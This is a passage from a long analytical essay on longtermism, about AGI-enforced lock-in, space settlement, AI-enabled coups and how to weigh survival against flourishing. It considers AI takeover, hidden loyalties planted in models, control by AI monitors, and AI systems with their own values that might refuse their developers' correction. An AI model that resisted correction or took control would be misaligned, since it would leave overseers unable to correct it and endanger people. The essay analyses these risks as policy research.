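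1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to do so. It could run the country itself, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
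4. As the working systems learn and change, reload the original and use it to check that they still have the same goal.

Human institutions have nothing like the last step, which Forethought compares to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

Improvements could last without a world government. A single country could secure them within its own borders for as long as it kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

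AGI could remove other sources of change too. With AGI, Stalin could have lived indefinitely as a digital copy and filled every post in the government and army with further copies. Rulers could design citizens who sincerely approve of them, and would then not need secret police. Even a democracy could stop its own moral progress if each generation designed the next to share its views. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it ever will, new technology will no longer upset the existing order.

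The first step is the hardest, because developers can't yet reliably give an AI system a precise goal and confirm that it has that goal. But F concerns only futures where civilisation survives, and in many of those, developers will have solved this problem. If they don't solve it, a takeover is the greater worry, and the AI systems that took over might lock in their own goals.

### The first owners of the stars

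The second mechanism is the division of space. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The race to claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever use could therefore begin soon after AGI.

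The first claims might last because a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, probably in full view. It would know only where its targets had been years earlier, so the defender could keep moving them at random. A cloud of dust around the system would also protect it, because the attacker would be travelling so fast that hitting even tiny particles would cause powerful explosions. The defender could also threaten to destroy everything worth taking. MacAskill thinks it is more likely than not that star systems favour defenders, though he isn't confident.

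If they do, the rules for the first allocation matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would take nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even with a carefully designed procedure, the designers' mistakes would be very hard to reverse.

*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that each group's values would become permanent along with its territory. In a note to his essay, MacAskill is more cautious, saying that secure ownership alone isn't lock-in because ideas can still spread between groups that never conquer each other. His view seems right. If groups could defend their stars, the distribution of power would become permanent, but the owners' values would become permanent only if the owners also lived indefinitely, fixed their own beliefs, or used an AGI to enforce their values.

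### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

A group might gain permanent power without the technology for it at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and use those twenty to secure forty. If AGI arrives during one of these periods, they can use it to make their rule permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A lead in technology could work in the same way. The first country or company to exploit the solar system's resources might have a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow every rival without fighting.

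Whether short periods of power add up to a permanent one depends on how the risk of losing it changes. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, the probability that the regime survives to time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the total risk over all time is finite. MacAskill notes that this requires h(t) to eventually fall faster than 1/t.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose a regime has a 20% risk of being overthrown in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 20% per period, the regime has only about a 0.2% chance of surviving 27 periods, or 1.3 billion years. If the risk instead halves each period, the regime has about a 65% chance of never falling. The leaders must therefore reduce the risk from each period to the next, even though the periods keep getting longer.

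People in power have often tried to do this. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning people also have reasons to hold on to power, since a liberal government that leaves its constitution open to change risks being replaced by a fascist one.

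The same process could preserve something better. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one if people used the first to protect the second. "Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

### A mediocre lock-in

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes the rights of digital beings and the allocation of space among the decisions that could become permanent once AGI exists. A society could get both wrong while doing almost everything else well.

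Suppose an alliance of democracies develops AGI first. It prevents a takeover, ends the danger of engineered pandemics, and guarantees everyone a generous income, good health and free speech. Its leaders fear that a later government will repeal these rights, so they adopt a charter and have an AGI enforce it. Two of the charter's clauses were negotiated hastily. One lets companies own the digital minds they create, subject to a ban on deliberate cruelty, and the other keeps nine-tenths of all star systems as nature reserves forever.

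Nearly all the minds that ever live in this civilisation are digital. They don't suffer, but their lives are only a fifth as good as they could be. If value is proportional to the share of star systems in use (0.1) and to the quality of the lives in them (0.2), this future is worth 0.02. A forecaster who set the threshold for doom at 0.001 would call this future a success, and so would most of the humans living in it. Changing the first clause could have multiplied its value by five, and changing the second by ten.

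The charter might last even if it allowed amendments, because the companies would lose money if the first clause changed, the digital minds have no vote, and the humans have little to complain about. MacAskill thinks some of the most important cases of lock-in are those where powerful people could change society but never choose to.

The loss is this large only if nobody ever corrects the clauses. If there were a 1% chance of correction each century, they would last about 10,000 years on average, which is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. So habit and vested interests would not be enough to cause the loss. A rich society with free speech seems more likely to notice its mistakes than a dictatorship, where nobody has to argue with the ruler. Some environmentalists would also deny that the second clause is a mistake.

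### Could fixed goals stay fixed?

An AGI that enforced a charter for millions of years would have to keep learning. New evidence would change its beliefs about how to achieve its goal, and new experience could change how it understood the goal itself. A system that had met only humans might interpret a rule to protect "persons" quite differently after a million years among minds that merge, divide and switch themselves off for centuries. Over long enough periods, such shifts could lead a system with a supposedly fixed goal to pursue almost anything.

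The four-step scheme partly addresses this problem. The original AGI starts from the same state each time someone reloads it, so small changes in its understanding can't build up. But it has never encountered the new minds, so someone has to describe them before it can say whether they are persons, and the description could influence its answer.

Another answer is that early choices can have lasting effects even if values change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out falls sharply. An American-led world and a Chinese-led world might both change beyond recognition and still have different outcomes. But if concepts drift far enough, any given outcome could become equally likely in both worlds, and then the early difference would have had no lasting effect.

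A regime might also end by chance. Rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, for example to keep an opponent guessing, and over a very long time an AGI's random choices might allow the regime to fall. MacAskill's condition on h(t) specifies when a fall is eventually certain. Any constant annual risk, however small, is enough. But a regime with an annual risk of one in 100 billion would have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, which is long enough for this purpose.

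Backup copies might bring the risk down that far. If each of ten copies has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail that year is 10⁻³⁰. But copies of one system share its flaws. If one unforeseen situation could make them all fail, the yearly risk might be close to one in a thousand, and the constitution would last about a thousand years.

### What the evidence can show

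Economists have studied how historical events affect societies generations later, but most of this work covers decades or centuries. The US Constitution has preserved some of its authors' values for more than two centuries, and MacAskill thinks those values might last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds the values into AI-enforced institutions. No historical record can show that an institution would last a billion years, which is about four million times as long as the Constitution has existed.

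The constant change of the past doesn't show that lock-in is impossible either. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The comparison illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. The case for lock-in depends on the mechanisms that would produce it, and no one has tested any of them. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", based only on some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which makes the argument in much more detail.

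*Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction and AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement rather than the result of a model, but it is consistent with thinking that surviving futures differ greatly. In the earlier four-outcome example, finding out whether the future will be worthless would remove only about 6% of the variance. The rest comes from differences among the other futures.

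Even if an effect would last, people may not know whether it would be good. Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* denies that anyone can justifiably believe that an action available today will have more than a negligible positive influence a billion years from now. He illustrates this with a case for starting a nuclear war. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14%. Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend the war. He thinks such stories are easy to invent, and that nobody has a good way to choose between them and the usual longtermist ones.

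Schwitzgebel's argument applies to survival work as much as to trajectory-improving work, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It is a reason to care more about the next few centuries, and he supports many of the longtermists' practical proposals on those grounds. Lock-in would make part of the problem easier, because an enforced rule would keep having effects whatever else happened. But people would still have to know which rule to choose, and someone could be confident that the first laws on digital minds will last forever without knowing what they should say.

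## What trajectory-improving work is and how it meets survival work

Most people who propose ways to raise F admit they don't know which laws or values would be best, so they look for ways to keep the big questions open longer or to improve how people eventually answer them. MacAskill gives the longest list of proposals in the final essay of *Better Futures*. He warns that nobody has examined them closely, and he expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

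### Preventing seizures of power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could make them unnecessary. MacAskill relies here on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A leader could acquire AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to their office. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model that a government later depends on. A small group could also keep for itself a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. If the winners then used AGI to make their rule permanent, nobody could correct their mistakes, so preventing the coup protects F even if the coup itself would kill no one.

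AI companies could train their models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and limit what even senior executives can do to them. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Some companies already endorse the general aim of preventing concentrated power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles in 2026 that oppose concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A leading company gives up very little by publishing such a statement, whereas limits on executives' access would constrain it more, and outsiders could check them.

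MacAskill also wants to stop today's autocracies from dominating the world after AGI. He suggests export controls, better protection against the theft of models, communication tools that are hard to censor, and faster AI development in democracies. He doesn't want any single democracy to dominate either, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or military service has less reason to listen to them. The chip industry depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which could use that position to insist on a share of control. MacAskill admits that some of these measures could contribute to an arms race. Speeding up AI development in democracies is the clearest case, since it leaves everyone less time to make the systems safe.

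### Choosing what AI systems value

MacAskill distinguishes three main goals in AI safety. A value-aligned system aims to do good. A corrigible system lets certain people correct it or shut it down. A controlled system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, for instance because other AI systems check its actions and report anything suspicious. Corrigibility and control mainly reduce the risk of a takeover, while value alignment could also make surviving futures better.

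If people stay in charge, they will probably rely heavily on AI advice. An AI adviser with good character might talk a president out of a cruel policy that a flattering one would help carry out. If people lose control, an AI system that cares about them a little might leave them a thriving society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, a takeover would otherwise leave nothing of value, and F is 0.1. If better training raised the average value of the takeover futures to 0.02, it would add 0.004 to the expected value of the future, as much as cutting the risk by four percentage points. But developers who lose control of their systems have probably also failed to give them good values, as MacAskill concedes. If the training worked in only one takeover in ten, the gain would fall to 0.0004.

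MacAskill wants AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to want to do whatever is good, even if that differs from what they now believe. A system with a sound way of revising its moral views could recover from a poor start, whereas one with fixed and slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because companies want predictable answers and no political controversy.

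The leading companies have at least written down what they are aiming for. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Faithfulness is the foundation and means more than literal obedience. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. The new version also includes guidance on supporting human oversight and on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. OpenAI acknowledges that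 its models don't yet fully behave this way.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models instead follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to the developers who build on its models and then to users. The company argues that if models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be ruling on morality for a very large number of people.

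Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a written constitution, which puts more weight on character and virtue than OpenAI's rules do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi thinks the gap has, if anything, widened. He objects that OpenAI removed passages telling its models to love humanity and be curious, and described this as deleting style guidance. His complaint fits MacAskill's argument. Whether a chatbot loves humanity makes little difference to most users, but it could matter a great deal if the system, or a successor trained the same way, escaped human control.

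Ordinary people have had some influence on these documents. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed parts of it where they didn't. The survey measured what people prefer now, but someone trying to raise F would also want to know what they would think after long reflection, which no survey can measure. In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill treats shaping the character of AI systems as a high-stakes opportunity that people already have and aren't using.

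### AI that helps people deliberate

Lawmakers might get a permanent law on digital minds wrong because nobody showed them the flaw in time. MacAskill therefore wants uses of AI such as fact-checking, forecasting, advising politicians and helping with diplomacy to arrive early and spread widely. He thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because governments are slow to buy new technology and officials may not trust it. An independent agency could rate models by whether they make their users' beliefs more accurate, and penalize true but misleading statements. Once models are good enough, donors could also pay for huge amounts of AI research on questions such as how to divide up space.

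Forethought has since published work on tools for collective reasoning and on "angel-on-the-shoulder" assistants. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *existential choices debate week* page asked for a "bargain solver", an AI system that would find the arrangement that gives each group as much as possible of what it cares about most. Such a tool could make moral trade much easier.

Good advice may change little, though. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods that represent people's wishes better than electing whoever gets the most first choices. Almost no major institution has adopted them, because a new voting method changes who holds power. MacAskill takes this as a reason to get decision procedures right early. But it also suggests that people with excellent AI advisers could ignore any advice that threatened their position.

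### Digital minds, space and expiry dates

Public discussion of digital minds has mostly been about whether AI systems are conscious and how to avoid making them suffer. Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare, and MacAskill would like other companies to do the same. He also wants an early debate about whether AI systems should own property, earn money or vote. Corporations already count as legal persons, so businesses may soon have commercial reasons to give AI agents similar rights. He doesn't expect AI systems to campaign for themselves, because the companies that profit from owning them can train them not to.

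A 2015 US law already lets Americans own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill suggests restrictions such as requiring international approval for large claims, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Toby Ord has proposed that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause could gain acceptance now without much resistance.

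That may become harder as one country pulls ahead. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. With such a lead, the United States would have more to lose by signing a treaty, but also more to offer China in a wider bargain over AI.

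MacAskill suggests setting expiry dates on decisions that people aren't yet wise enough to make. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

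The democratic charter in the earlier example treated digital minds badly and left most of space unused. An expiry clause might have given people a chance to correct these faults. But powerful groups could fight over the new terms at every renewal, and MacAskill worries that they could spend enormous resources doing so. Expiry dates could also weaken survival work. If a treaty against engineered pathogens lapsed because its members couldn't agree on a replacement, the danger would return.

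### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, proposes viatopia as the overall aim for this work. Society would first get into a good position to reach a good future, without having to know in advance what that future looks like. The essay compares this to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life. One possible viatopia is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Ord had earlier argued for, a stable period in which people, safe from catastrophe, would debate what kind of society to build.

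MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, and their descendants have usually found the ideal repellent. "Protopians", Kevin Kelly's term, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks solving problems one at a time can't work during a rapid transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

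MacAskill's provisional description of a viatopia includes material abundance, advanced science, the ability to trade and avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments would win over time, and many different futures would remain possible. Almost anyone could endorse a list this broad, but it doesn't settle his own example, a dispute over whether to put abundance or low risk first, because it includes both.

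The arrangements would also have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them, which comes close to locking in procedures. If the procedures had a hidden bias, such as giving no voice to digital minds, the same stability would protect the bias. A viatopia needs some way to change its rules that would-be dictators can't exploit, and the essay leaves that problem for later.

### When "survival" includes an AI civilisation

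Low catastrophic risk is one of the conditions for a viatopia, so building one would involve a good deal of survival work. How much of the work counts as survival work or trajectory-improving work depends on what has to survive. This issue arose in the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked users whether the next talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures where "we survive". A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so "we" would have survived even if AI systems killed every human and continued without them.

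MacAskill pointed out that this definition moved most AI safety and alignment work to the side of improving futures, so he expected few people to both understand the question properly and vote for reducing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted for improving futures for this reason. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention but would rarely end all Earth-originating intelligence, which led another user to ask whether he had misread the scale. William Kiely thought the footnote completely changed the question's natural meaning, so he ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction. The Forum published the final vote as an image in its wrap-up, *Best of* (2025), but any average would combine answers to different questions.

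Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a world of AI systems without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about ethics would then disagree about what extinction is, and asked how to classify a world where one small part of an AI system had some value. The definition affects how work to prevent an event is classified, and each cell of the table gives that classification.

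| Event | Extinction of humans | Extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence | SF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills all humans and no other intelligent species evolves | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| AI kills all humans and builds a worthless civilisation | Survival | Trajectory-improving | Survival |
| AI kills all humans and builds a civilisation worth 0.05 | Survival | Trajectory-improving | Trajectory-improving |
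| AI takes over, humans live on, and the future is worth almost nothing | Trajectory-improving | Trajectory-improving | Survival |
| A human dictator locks in a future worth 0.05 | Trajectory-improving | Trajectory-improving | Trajectory-improving |

The definition also affects estimates of the risk. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Moorhouse put the chance that all Earth-originating intelligence dies out this century at much less than 1%. He could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI systems behind. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% to a broader event, a catastrophe this century that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development, gave about 90% without such a halt, because he doubts that AI successors would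 count as life or matter morally. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about what AI will do, but Moorhouse and Colbourn could also expect the same takeover and classify it differently.

MacAskill suggested replacing the two options with four: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligence has a future, making human control more likely, improving futures that humans control, and improving futures that AI systems control. Cotton-Barratt would put the first two aims in one group and the last two in another, which again groups preventing takeover with preventing extinction. Tyler John, a philosopher and adviser to donors, tentatively offered a simpler contrast between ensuring that humans have final control over AI and ensuring that they do good things with it. John's version is closest to how most people who worry about takeover see the choice, but it omits improving AI-controlled futures,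 which MacAskill thinks some people should work on.

### Work that serves both aims

Several participants thought the choice between survival and flourishing was artificial. jackva (*jackva's quick takes*) saw little point in debating it, since few projects predictably favor one over the other. Most work on existential risk, he argued, both makes extinction less likely and improves the futures in which people survive. He also feared that talk of trading one against the other would put off possible allies.

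Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view through a different argument. In a March 2025 post in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, he described the situation as something of a race to get a good reflective process in charge before a bad one takes over. An AI takeover or a human takeover could put a bad process in charge, so preventing either helps. Tools for reasoning and coordination would help build the good process and help people notice and avoid disasters. He thought this kind of work had more leverage than work aimed only at improving the future, such as spreading good values.

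Much of the practical work on preventing power grabs also helps against AI takeover. Safeguards that stop a company's staff from secretly altering a model also make it harder for a rogue AI inside the company to do so. Testing for hidden loyalties could also reveal unintended aims. Training a model to have good values could help with both problems, provided the model still accepts correction.

Preventing pandemics and wars that wouldn't kill everyone can still raise F. MacAskill thinks a catastrophe that killed billions could destroy existing democracies and leave survivors less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. He also suspects the world is more democratic now than it would typically be if history were rerun, so democracy might not return. A pandemic that kills billions is far more likely than one that kills everyone, so preventing this social damage could be a large part of the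 long-term value of pandemic defence. A catastrophe might also frighten people into preparing better, but MacAskill doubts the effect would be large. He points out that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic now than before Covid-19, and that the subject has become more political.

### Where the aims conflict

Survival work and trajectory work probably conflict most seriously over centralising AI development. A country or coalition well ahead of its rivals could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead, and a single international project would end the race. Either would give developers more time for safety. But whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. MacAskill thinks the most promising versions divide power among companies within the leading country, among a coalition of democracies, or across a fully global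 project. Each keeps some checks on power, but more people would have to agree before anyone could slow down.

His five-factor model gives a surprising argument for centralisation. It multiplies five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If different people decide each factor independently, the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If one decision-maker settles all five and gets the same score on each, it is 1/6, or about 0.17. The average score on each factor is the same in both cases, but the single decision-maker is much more likely to score high on all five at once. Even if the single decision-maker's scores were all 28% lower, the expected product would be about the same as the independent group's.

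However, no score in this model can fall below zero, so even the worst ruler scores no lower than an empty universe. People mainly fear concentrated power because a ruler might do much worse than leave the universe empty. Shared information could also make separate decisions go well together without putting one person in charge. MacAskill warns against trying to put the "right" people in power because others will resist, the people chosen may be less responsible than they seemed, and those who gain power often fail to use it as nobly as they intended.

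A similar conflict arises over whether AI should simply obey. A perfectly obedient system would never seize power for itself, but it would help anyone who gained control of it seize power. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi argued that an earlier version of the Spec would let anyone with access at the level of the platform's own rules point the system at any objective. A system with values of its own might refuse to help with a coup, but it might also refuse to let its developers correct it.

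The SF model gives a rough idea of how much risk better values would justify. Suppose that giving AI systems more independent values raised the risk of a worthless takeover by one percentage point. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, F would need to rise by only about 0.13 percentage points to make up for it. With S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, it would need to rise by about 0.8 percentage points. Someone with MacAskill's estimates could therefore accept much more risk for the sake of better values than someone who expects survivors to do well anyway. Neither calculation includes the people who might die in the takeover. MacAskill still wants work on corrigibility and control to continue, partly because it gives people more time to get the values right. Developers could also keep systems obedient in general but train them to refuse a short list of requests, including help with a coup.

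Giving AI systems rights could lower or raise the risk of humans losing control of them. A system that can earn money and refuse bad treatment has less reason to rebel, and having to pay AI workers would slow AI research. But systems that own property and vote could gain power lawfully, and MacAskill thinks granting too many rights too early would increase that risk.

Some trajectory-improving work also sets people against one another, which preventing extinction usually doesn't. In the symposium, John offered the deliberately cynical view that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values. Ozzie Gooen, in the discussion thread, observed that if utilitarians secured another 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else would have 5% less. He thought it made sense to study much of this in private, but that is unlikely to reassure everyone else. The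 objection is strong against efforts to spread one's own values, but weak against expiry clauses or limits on executives' access to AI models, because these keep any one group, including the people who propose them, from taking over.

### The best future or a better one

Even people who agree to work on F can disagree about whether to aim for the best futures or to improve the likely ones. The question came up in April 2026, when Moorhouse answered readers' questions during the Effective Altruism Forum's week on Forethought's series (Tremlett (2026), *Better Futures Highlight Week*). The series compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. One reader compared society instead to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. He argued that Forethought itself expects we will probably miss the island, so it would be wiser to improve the ship and move reliably into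 better waters than to steer for the island.

Moorhouse saw two worries. The first is that the plan most likely to produce a great future might be bad overall, such as giving one group enormous power and hoping it chooses well. He agreed this could happen, and said nobody should maximise the chance of a great future regardless of the other consequences. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, as Maxipok is. The second is that the plan with the highest expected value might itself usually end badly. Moorhouse had some sympathy with people who would refuse to follow such a plan, since the action with the highest expected value isn't always the right one.

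He hoped the two approaches would mostly lead to the same recommendations in practice, since concentrated power, for example, looks bad on both. The reader answered with a point that the philosopher Gerald Gaus calls "The Choice" in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. The nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome, as when climbing the nearest hill takes a walker away from the highest mountain.

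Suppose modest reforms would reliably lead to a permanent future worth 0.05, while a more radical course might reach 0.9 but would otherwise end at 0.01. The radical course has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 4.5%. At 5%, it would still fail 19 times out of 20. Nobody can estimate the odds of reaching a near-best civilisation well enough to tell 5% from 4%.

The calculation assumes the reforms are permanent. If people could still try for something better later, they would lose little by accepting the modest improvement now. Expiry dates and limits on early claims to space are meant to keep that option open, so they are useful to people on both sides of this argument.

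## How tractable each kind of work is

Keeping options open is worth paying for only if the money would really keep them open, and would do more good there than in preventing a pandemic or a takeover. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, writes the value of an extra dollar as a product:

The value gained per extra dollar equals (value gained ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

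The value of extra work on a problem is the product of the problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. MacAskill and Trammell put the scale of non-flourishing at about 100 times that of non-survival. On that estimate, survival work comes out ahead only if it has a combined advantage of more than a hundredfold in tractability and neglectedness.

### How neglected each problem is

US agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, 340 million Americans should together be willing to pay about $3.4 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill and Trammell make this calculation in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), though they say only that the sum is over $1 trillion. They think it shows a latent demand for survival, part of which will turn into money and political attention as the dangers become harder to deny. They don't expect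 anyone to spend the full amount.

Clay (2025) doubts this in *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13.2 million, but the average fine for a workplace death is $12,000, less than a thousandth as much. In their own symposium, Tremlett added that the government would spend far more than $10 million each to free a few hostages, and that it probably passes up much cheaper ways of saving lives.

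A fine is a poor guide to what people would pay to stay alive, so Clay's comparison is weaker than it seems. The exact value placed on a life also hardly matters. One commenter used what Britain's health system will pay for an extra year of life to estimate about $3 million per life, which would still make the 0.1-point cut in risk worth $1 trillion. The main doubt is whether people act on such a preference before a disaster. By Jones's estimate, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, but by then the disease was already killing them. The American AI safety institute still gets about $10 million a year.

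Flourishing has no comparable reserve of support. Hardly anyone even vaguely wants resources beyond the solar system to be put to their best use. Still fewer people want to make sure that a misaligned AI system does something worthwhile after it has killed everyone. MacAskill and Trammell expect society to keep ignoring these issues even if there were signs that the issues were pressing. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, counting both money and labour and adjusting for quality.

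A rough count is consistent with that. *The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026), an essay whose author works at Forethought, estimates that about ten people work specifically on near-best futures. If each costs $300,000 a year, the total is $3 million. The British and American AI safety institutes together have about $90 million a year, thirty times as much. Adding AI companies' safety teams would widen the gap, and adding people who study AI-enabled coups or AI welfare would narrow it. MacAskill and Trammell also think private donations go further on flourishing, because Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that supported work on takeover and pandemics, would not want to fund many areas of flourishing work.

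Whether flourishing is neglected depends on how broadly one defines it. In Tremlett's discussion thread, the user OllieBase objected that nearly every political movement, from environmentalists to libertarians, is trying to improve humanity's future. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are thinking about how to live with AGI once it is common. The estimate of 10 to 100 depends on Shiller's narrower definition. Specific problems can still be neglected in areas where many people work. For example, many people work against autocracy, but very few of them work on how AI could help soldiers carry out a coup.

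Tyler John pointed out in the symposium that competition from powerful people is also a kind of crowding. Anyone who tries to redistribute power today has to compete with everyone else who wants it. He thought the neglected opportunities were changes that leave the current distribution of power alone and take effect late enough that few people alive now have a stake in the result.

### Why flourishing may be harder to raise

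The indifference that makes flourishing neglected could also make it hard to improve. A campaigner only has to inform people who want to survive but underestimate the danger, but would have to persuade people who don't care how distant galaxies are used to start caring. In the March 2025 symposium, OscarD asked MacAskill which effect was stronger. MacAskill thought that neglectedness outweighed the loss of tractability, but by August he and Trammell judged that the two roughly cancelled out.

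Some proposals would also meet resistance. People who profit from AI systems have reason to oppose giving those systems rights, even if doing so would be best in the long run. By contrast, David Moss suggested that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI, though his early research didn't suggest this.

According to Forethought, the two kinds of work also differ in who has to act. A single foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, or subsidise far-UVC lighting, which disinfects air with ultraviolet light. A single company can invest in alignment. But rules on AI rights or space settlement need legislation, often in several countries, so people who may not think the issue matters have to agree to them.

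The contrast has exceptions on both sides. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need as much international agreement as anything in space law. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that only a few people, even in the leading AI companies, have primary responsibility for their systems' character. Persuading those people takes no treaty, and it could be one of the easiest ways to raise F if AI systems come to make a large share of society's decisions.

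The lack of feedback is a more serious difficulty. An engineer can measure how many viruses a lamp kills, and an alignment researcher can count how often a model cheats on a test, but nobody can check whether a reform adopted now will improve the year 3000. Moorhouse made a similar point about AI advisers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, saying that a skill is much easier to train when there is plenty of uncontroversial data on what counts as success. People don't agree on what good moral reasoning looks like, so an AI system could learn to tell them what they want to hear.

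They don't agree on what a good future looks like, either. Moorhouse described some people as wanting a future that stays recognisably human in its values, and others as thinking that a great future must differ radically from the present, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent a catastrophe, but after that they could work against each other. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now. Preventing extinction, Tremlett argued, is something most moral outlooks recommend. Another user replied that if every future looks bad by the standards of people outside it, the case for making sure there is one gets weaker too.

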